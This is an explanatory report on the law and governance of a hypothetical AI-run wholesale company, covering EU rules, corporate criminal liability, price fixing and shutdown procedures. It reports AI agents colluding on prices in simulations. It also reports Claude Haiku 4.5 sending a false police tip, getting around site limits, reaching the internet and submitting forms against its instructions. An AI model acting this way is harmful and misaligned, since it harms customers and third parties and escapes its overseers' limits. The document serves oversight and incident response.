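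Governments sometimes relax these requirements, as Utah did for Nolla's acne prescriptions, but a company can't relax them itself. The invented company avoids the rule on hazardous goods as long as its suppliers ship solvents directly to the customer. If it kept its own stock, it would need a trained person where the goods are packed, and a director working from home could not honestly sign.

### The EU AI Act

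For uses it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires a human who can understand the system and stop it, rather than a signature.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. The provider must build the system so that a person can oversee it effectively while it runs, which includes noticing faults, overriding its decisions and switching it off. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that this person must also stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each action, and a reviewer who is aware of automation bias can still be affected by it.

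Article 26 covers the deployer, the company that uses the system. According to VDE, a German technical association, a deployer must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that the deployer must tell affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system. Three directors would have the authority to oversee the system, but they might need training, and a company without employees has nobody else to assign.

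Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It does not include choosing a glove supplier or pricing a box of gloves, so most of the invented company's work would fall outside Articles 14 and 26 even if the company moved to Germany. As a Delaware company, it comes under the Act only if someone uses its agents' output in the EU.

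Hiring by AI, however, will be a high-risk use under EU rules from December 2027. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, for example, the agent Mona recruited the staff. Systems already on the EU market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but a company whose AI provider keeps replacing the model could not rely on this exemption for long.

A company can also become a provider unintentionally. Under Article 25, a business that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk task, such as screening job applicants, takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, so a small company could end up responsible for the design of a model it cannot inspect.

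Article 4 already applies to every deployer the Act covers, whatever the agents do. It used to require deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The measures must also cover other people who operate AI on the company's behalf, which would probably include directors.

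### Automated decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes about a person without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). It covers only decisions that have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, she can demand that a human review the decision.

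The glove order is outside Article 22 because it concerns a university and a supplier, not an individual. The article could apply if the invented company sold to individuals in the EU and an agent refused credit to, for example, a self-employed chemist in Munich.

A decision might still count as automated even if a director clicks "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A director who accepted every recommendation would add very little human involvement, even if a log recorded each approval.

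The EU is revising the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reports that a member-state draft dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on October 21. Talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the talks finish.

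### How a company commits a crime

Suppose an AI agent tells a customer that a glove resists acid for an hour, although the data sheet it has just opened lists ten minutes. The customer places a $20,000 order. A human who did this knowingly would have committed fraud, but it is much less clear whether the company has.

In US federal courts, a company is guilty if an employee or legal agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this rule, known as respondeat superior, in 1909. It can apply even when managers have forbidden the act. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier, against his managers' instructions. But software is neither an employee nor a legal agent. If no human lied about the gloves, the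 court has no person's crime to attribute to the company.

English courts used to look for an offender who was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, which made large companies very hard to convict. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that from December 2023 a senior manager's offence was enough to convict a company of an economic crime, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all crimes. Section 250 of the Act took effect on June 29. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says that the section applies to companies of every size and that a good compliance programme is no defence. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that it also covers some foreign companies.

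A person's role makes them a senior manager, whatever their job title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term is likely to cover individuals who play a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the business runs. All three directors would qualify. An outside engineer who writes the agents' goals might also qualify, and a board could easily overlook this. An AI agent would not qualify, because it is not an individual and cannot commit an offence.

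The UK also has offences of failing to prevent a crime. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams mentions one for bribery, from 2010, and one for fraud, from 2023. Since September 2025, the fraud offence has made a large organisation guilty if someone working for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A large organisation meets at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An AI-run company with no staff could still qualify on turnover and assets, but the invented company is far too small.

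In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that when an algorithm does the work that employees' thinking used to do, courts should sometimes treat the company as knowing what the algorithm stores and intending what it decides. Otherwise a company could escape criminal liability by replacing its staff with software. His proposal draws on some philosophers' argument that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if she relies on it the way other people rely on memory.

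| Rule | If a director told the agent to lie | If no human knew about the lie |
|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | The company is guilty | Probably not guilty, though courts have yet to settle this |
| UK section 250 | The company is guilty | Not guilty, because no senior manager committed an offence |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | The invented company is too small, but a large one is guilty unless it had reasonable procedures | Even a large company could argue that no person committed fraud |
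| Diamantis's proposal | The company is guilty | Guilty, if the agent formed part of the company's decision-making |

Diamantis's proposal works well for this lie, because the agent had opened the data sheet and then contradicted it. It is less convincing if the sheet was one of a million files that no agent had read, because the company would then be treated as knowing far more than any human staff could. The presumptions in Delaware's AIC bill have the same weakness. It is also hard to tell an agent that set out to deceive a customer from one that made up a number.

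It might be better to extend the failure-to-prevent offences to software. A company would be guilty if its agent did something that would be fraud if a person had done it knowingly, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would still have to show what the agent had in its files, but not that it had a guilty mind, and directors would have a strong reason to supervise it. No such law exists. Two bills in the US Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither has become law, and neither would cover the lie about the gloves, because both are limited to hacking.

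### When a director can be guilty

A director normally commits a crime only if she takes part in it with the necessary intent. Avoiding the facts does not always protect her, because if someone strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it, US courts treat her as if she knew it. A director who had messages to competitors left out of her weekly report because she guessed what they contained would risk being treated as if she had read them.

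Some US offences require no knowledge of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them to doctors. Some were mislabelled or too weak. The jury convicted the company's president, Joseph Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although there was no proof that he knew anything was wrong.

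John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had left the problem to staff he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and did not, though he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

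This rule, the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine, applies mainly to food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. Gloves for examining patients are medical devices, unlike ordinary laboratory gloves. If an agent added examination gloves to the catalogue and shipped a leaky batch, the director who serves as president could be guilty of a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison, even if she had never heard of the product. She would struggle to argue that she was powerless, because she can switch the agents off. This is another reason for the full board to decide on new lines of business.

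The doctrine suits AI-run companies better than most criminal law because it does not depend on anyone's intent. But it could be very unfair. Park could send a manager to look at the warehouse, whereas three part-time directors might go to prison for one of the 20,000 actions their company took in a week. The UK has a fairer version for workplace safety, under which a director is guilty if the company's offence resulted from her consent, connivance or neglect. A director who had checked carefully would have a good defence.

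### Agents that fix prices

Price fixing is probably the crime the invented company's agents are most likely to commit, because agents have already done it in simulations. Suppose the invented company and two other wholesalers sell the same gloves for $10 a box. The invented company's sales agent emails the other two companies' agents, and they agree to charge at least $11. No director at any of the companies knows. Each company sells 24,000 boxes at that price over the next year, so customers pay $72,000 too much.

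Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans "every contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", as Judge McKee (2026) quotes it. In Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, the lawyer Arman Oruc uses petrol stations to explain what is allowed. An owner may copy the price across the street, but may not phone the other owner to ask whether he will stick to it. The agents' emails are equivalent to that phone call. Oruc is unsure how anyone will monitor or contain such deals between agents.

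In a civil case, the company would have a weak argument that there was no agreement because no human mind took part. The Sherman Act covers contracts, and Delaware law already lets two programs form a contract that no human has read. A company that enforces its agents' deals with customers would struggle to disown the illegal deals they make. US claimants can recover three times their loss, in this case $216,000. They could collect all of it from the invented company, which would have no right to make the other two contribute.

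A criminal conviction would be much harder to get, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement. The three directors did not, and the company has no guilty employee whose intent a court could attribute to it. If a director later found the emails and let the arrangement continue, prosecutors could charge both her and the company. The maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual.

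EU competition law may offer a better model. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian bid-rigging case, the Court of Justice held that a company is responsible for an outside contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, knew about the collusion, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. If courts treated an AI agent like that contractor, a board that had read about Andon Labs' simulated cartels could hardly claim that its agent's collusion was unforeseeable.

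### Shared software and matching prices

Recent US cases concern competitors that use the same pricing software rather than agents that email each other. On July 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels. The hotels allegedly gave private data on prices and occupancy to a software company, Cendyn, and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, PYMNTS reports. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim go ahead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

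Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the trial judge in the Atlantic City case found no allegation that the hotels' data was pooled. The appeals court read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data together with its competitors'. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* emphasises that the ruling is about whether the claim is plausible. Nobody has yet proved that the hotels fixed prices.

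US enforcers have taken a similar view. In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the trial court in the Atlantic City case that hotels may not use an algorithm to do what would be illegal for a person. The Justice Department also sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict its use of private data and change features that helped landlords align their rents, according to *AI 定價不能成為聯手漲價的掩護* in the Taiwanese newspaper 經濟日報. The newspaper contrasts this with a British case from 2016, which was simpler because people at two Amazon sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry out the agreement.

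The three wholesalers might well rent their agents from the same AI developer. Using the same model is not a conspiracy, but the risk would rise sharply if the developer used one wholesaler's private prices to advise another. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends contracts that prevent the sharing of confidential data and a process that keeps pricing decisions independent. The invented company's contract with the developer should ban such sharing.

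The agents might also arrive at $11 just by watching one another's public prices. That is generally legal, because there is no agreement. It may also be common, because even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports. PYMNTS's *Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?* argues that high prices often come from poorly designed algorithms and that more sophisticated ones tend to compete harder. That argument is less reassuring when agents can email one another, as they could in Andon Labs' simulation.

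Private bargaining between agents may leave no evidence for investigators, according to PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk*. The invented company can avoid most of this danger by blocking its agents from contacting competitors and logging every outside message in full. The log also helps if the block fails. The Justice Department's leniency policy can spare the first company to report a cartel from prosecution, but only if it reports promptly after discovering the problem. The other two wholesalers have copies of the same emails, so a director who finds them should call a lawyer that day.

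## Stopping the agents, handling an incident and showing that the board is real

A director who finds that her company's agents have been fixing prices must stop them and call a lawyer. Any one of the three directors should be able to stop the agents alone, at any hour and without the agents' cooperation, but restarting them should require two directors. Stopping the agents can take minutes, though the fault may go unnoticed for months before that. Customers will still expect their deliveries while the agents are off.

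### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

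The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone. The police website marked the false tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

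Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The invented company's agents would take about 200,000 actions in 72 days.

The delay was partly due to Anthropic first looking elsewhere. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that it began reviewing its records in July with cybersecurity tests meant to run offline, and only later included tests on live websites. There were also a great many records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed some that mattered, and a second of about 481 million, from which a filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Nobody had complained, because a spam filter had kept the message from the only people who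 could have done so. Technical checks seem to have taken up part of the last nine days, since ITmedia reports that Anthropic told the police once it had finished them.

Anthropic can stop its models quickly once it knows of a problem. On July 23 its staff found signs that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic halted all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents it had found by then dated from April.

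Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and other cases, such as models getting around a fee for data. Anthropic judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". It stopped the test that produced the tip, then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It also restricted the models' web tools and is fixing or removing training exercises that encourage models to work around restrictions. The new safeguards blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A board should therefore test a fix on faults that whoever built it has not seen.

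In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A company that does not want its agents to submit forms therefore needs software that blocks submission.

The invented company could list the few kinds of outside contact its agents need, such as emails to known customers, payments and carrier bookings. Ordinary software would block everything else and report the attempt to a director. If an agent tried to submit a form on a police website, the attempt would appear in the next report even if nobody had anticipated it.

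### The procedure for a bad day

Suppose a university safety officer emails one of the directors at 10 on a Tuesday morning to say that a student has burned her hand through the company's gloves. The agents have sold the same gloves to six other customers. The table gives a procedure with sample targets.

| Step | Who may act | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the report could be true | Any director | 10 minutes |
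| Suspend the agents' payments and system access | Any director, alone | 10 minutes more |
| Keep urgent deliveries and payments going | The director who knows laboratory supplies | The same day |
| Preserve the records | Automatic, with one director checking | The same day |
| Tell those affected, the insurer and the authorities | Any director for safety warnings, otherwise the director who knows law | One hour for safety warnings, 24 hours for the rest unless the law sets a shorter limit |
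| Restart | Two directors | None |

The director does not need proof before she stops the agents. The company buys about $15,000 of stock a day. If all of it is marked up like the gloves, from $9 to $11 a box, a day without sales would cost about $3,300 in gross profit. Even a 1% chance of $600,000 in claims is a larger expected loss, at $6,000. If she can tell that only the glove orders are at fault, she can suspend just the agents that handle safety equipment and lose much less.

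She should first block payments at the bank, then block outgoing email and orders, and then revoke the agents' other passwords and keys. Thoughtworks recommends a stop mechanism "the agent cannot rewrite", which rules out a message asking the agents to stop. She also has to cancel scheduled jobs and any access the agents have passed to other agents, or some agents may keep working.

Software can be the first to stop the agents when no director is awake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, for Anthropic's own tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The invented company should reserve automatic stops for a few serious warning signs, such as an attempt to edit the log. Its monitor raises about 44 flags a day, mostly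 false alarms, and stopping the agents for each one would leave them little time to work.

### Why stopping can do harm

After its agents stop, the company still owes everything they have promised. A carrier may be holding enzymes that will spoil by evening, and a hospital laboratory may be waiting for chemicals to test patients' blood. Some jobs will be half finished. If an agent has paid a supplier but not recorded the payment, a restarted agent may pay again.

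Suppose 300 orders are open when the agents stop. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 30 hours, more than the whole board works in a week. Ordinary software should keep a list of open orders, sorted by what will happen if nobody acts that day. If 30 of them are urgent, one director can handle those in three hours. The directors' contracts should require extra hours in an emergency, and the company could arrange for a freelance buyer or another wholesaler to help. The company should pay insurance premiums and taxes by standing orders that the agents do not control.

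Customers may also lose confidence. Under Delaware's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer with reasonable grounds to doubt that the goods will come can send the seller a written demand for assurance. If the seller gives none within a reasonable time, 30 days at most, the buyer can treat the contract as broken. A short, honest message to customers on the first day would prevent many of these demands.

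### Records, warnings and restart

Each line of the log should go to storage where the agents can add entries but cannot change or delete them. On the day of an incident, a director also needs to save the agents' instructions, permissions and messages, the version of the model, and the glove supplier's data sheet. She should ask the AI provider to keep its own records, which it may otherwise delete on a schedule. US federal courts can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. Old records are also useful. In August, Anthropic found an intrusion from January only because it still had the transcripts.

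The company should warn customers about physical danger without waiting for the investigation. As soon as the agents have stopped, a director should phone all seven customers and tell them not to use the gloves, even if she may have to apologise later for a false alarm. She should then notify the insurer, because a policy may limit cover if the company reports a claim late.

Who she must tell depends on what went wrong. A US distributor that learns of a dangerous defect in a consumer product generally has 24 hours to report it to the federal product-safety regulator, though that rule probably doesn't cover gloves sold only to laboratories. If the agents had leaked personal data, the company would normally have 60 days to tell affected residents under Delaware law, and usually 72 hours to tell the data-protection regulator under the GDPR.

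Two directors should agree on the restart, because the one who stopped the agents may be under pressure to resume sales. They should find out what caused the fault or, if they can't, keep that type of work away from the agents. The agents should then pass the trial on old orders that a new model has to pass, and go back to the first stage of supervision.

The board should rehearse the whole procedure every three months and after any change of model, bank or password, with a different director acting alone each time. A switch that breaks between quarterly rehearsals would stay broken for six or seven weeks on average, so the board should also test just the switch every month. When the agents' monthly spending authority comes up for renewal, the directors could let it lapse for ten minutes and check that the bank refuses a $1 payment.

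### When a director leaves, the model disappears or the money runs out

A Delaware director can resign at any time by giving notice. If all three resign, nobody is directing the company, but the agents can keep trading until their spending authority expires, unless a former director who has stayed on as president stops them. Any officer or shareholder can then call a meeting to elect a new board, or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. Directors can also set a later date for their resignation, which lets them vote on their successors.

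Directors who resign during a crisis may breach their duty by doing so. In a 2013 case about the mining company Puda Coal, independent directors had resigned after learning that the chairman had allegedly taken the company's main business for himself. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim against them, and the judge criticised them for leaving the company in his hands. Directors who discovered an agent fixing prices and resigned without switching it off could face similar criticism.

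A supplier can withdraw its model with almost no warning. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The order restricted use by foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, B2B News (2026) reported. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days before.

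The supplier can end the service, but that gives it no authority over the company. If it does so, the board is still in charge but may have nobody to do the work. The invented company should therefore keep a second developer's model tested and ready, and let that model make only repeat purchases at first. The company also needs its own copy of the agents' instructions and order history. Without a substitute model, the directors would have to stop taking orders and finish the open ones by hand.

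An insolvent company's board keeps its powers until a court process begins. The invented company's board would therefore stay in charge even if a $5 million judgment left the company owing far more than it has. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue its directors on the company's behalf, though the directors may try in good faith to save the business. UK law is stricter. Once directors should realise that the company has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation, they must take every step they ought to take to reduce creditors' losses, or a court may make them contribute money.

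If the company files for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee takes control of its property and needs the court's permission to keep the business running. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the board usually stays in charge under the court's supervision.

Agents could do a lot of damage in either process by continuing as normal. They might buy on credit that the company cannot repay, or take customers' money for goods that will never arrive. They might also pay whichever supplier sends the most reminders, and a trustee can often recover such payments if the company made them in the 90 days before the filing. The directors should block credit purchases and advance payments as soon as they doubt that the company can pay its debts. When a trustee takes over, the agents should already be switched off, and the trustee should get every password that day.

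### The moral crumple zone

After an accident involving an automated system, people may blame someone who had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for researchers who study people at work.

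We Robot's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* summarises cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. As autopilots took over more of the flying, people still focused on the pilot's responsibility. In one of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the crew with a problem they did not understand.

A director of the invented company could end up in the same position. Suppose the glove order was the 60th of 73 flags she checked that week, and she gave it six minutes. The founder, the AI provider and the other directors could all blame her for approving it. But she did not choose the model or set the number of flags, and she may have voted for a $300 laboratory test that her colleagues refused to pay for. A freelance buyer hired to check flags would be even easier to blame and would have no vote.

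The opposite worry is that directors will blame the AI. They could say that the agent chose the gloves, that nobody can explain why, and that three people cannot read 20,000 actions a week. All of this may be true, but the directors chose to let agents buy safety equipment, decided how much checking to pay for and could have switched the agents off.

A board can excuse itself and blame the buyer for the same accident. It is fairer to ask what each person could have changed, and whether she had the time and information to see that a change was needed. The buyer might be responsible for ignoring a data sheet that was open on the screen, while the board should be responsible for the number of flags, the missing laboratory test and the decision to keep trading. Minutes that record how each director voted, including when she was outvoted, make each director's responsibility much easier to establish.

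### Nominee directors

Courts have long dealt with directors who leave the decisions to someone else. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), Lillian Pritchard was a director of a family reinsurance brokerage whose sons took millions of dollars of clients' money. She knew almost nothing about the business and never read its annual accounts, which would have revealed the withdrawals. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to treat her as a figurehead and upheld a judgment of about $10 million against her estate. Delaware law requires stronger proof before a careless director has to pay, but it also does not hold nomin
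ees to a lower standard.

In England, a director nominated by a shareholder may keep that shareholder's interests in mind, but she must use her own judgment and put the company first. Under the Companies Act, people whose instructions the board usually follows are "shadow directors", and they can owe duties to the company themselves.

An AI agent cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person. A court can treat a founder as a shadow director if the board always does what the founder wants, but if the board always does what the agents propose, there may be nobody else to hold responsible. A nominee director who approves everything an AI suggests could therefore face a greater risk of liability than one who obeys a human.

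### Tests for a nominal board

A university, lender or insurer that deals with an AI-run company can ask for evidence that its board does some work. The table lists five tests for the invented company.

| Test | What to ask for | Sign of a nominal board | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | Calendars, and a list of each director's other jobs | A director with 20 similar posts | Directors can log hours without doing much |
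| Proposals refused or changed | A year of the agents' proposals, with the board's decisions | No changes at all | Directors can make trivial changes to look busy |
| Warnings acted on | Five complaints chosen by the outsider, with dates and results | Complaints that no director saw, or that changed nothing | The worst complaints may be missing from the file |
| Independent information | The evidence behind the last ten major decisions | Everything came from the agents | An outside expert may have relied on the agents' data |
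| Power to stop | Rehearsal records, or a demonstration | Only the AI provider or the founder can do it | The directors may have the power but never use it |

Arithmetic makes some of these tests stricter. A director with 20 such posts, at 8 hours a week each, would need to work 160 of the week's 168 hours. If 3% of the agents' proposals were bad and the board received 300 a year, the chance that all 300 were good would be about one in 9,000. A board that approved all of them either has exceptionally good agents or isn't reading the proposals. An outsider could find out which by asking how many planted faults the directors caught.

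The power to stop the agents is the hardest of the five to fake. A large customer could require a demonstration in its contract, on a day of its choosing. During a video call, one director would block the agents' payments, and the bank would refuse a test payment. The customer could then ask when a director last used that power because of a complaint, and how long the complaint had waited before the director acted.
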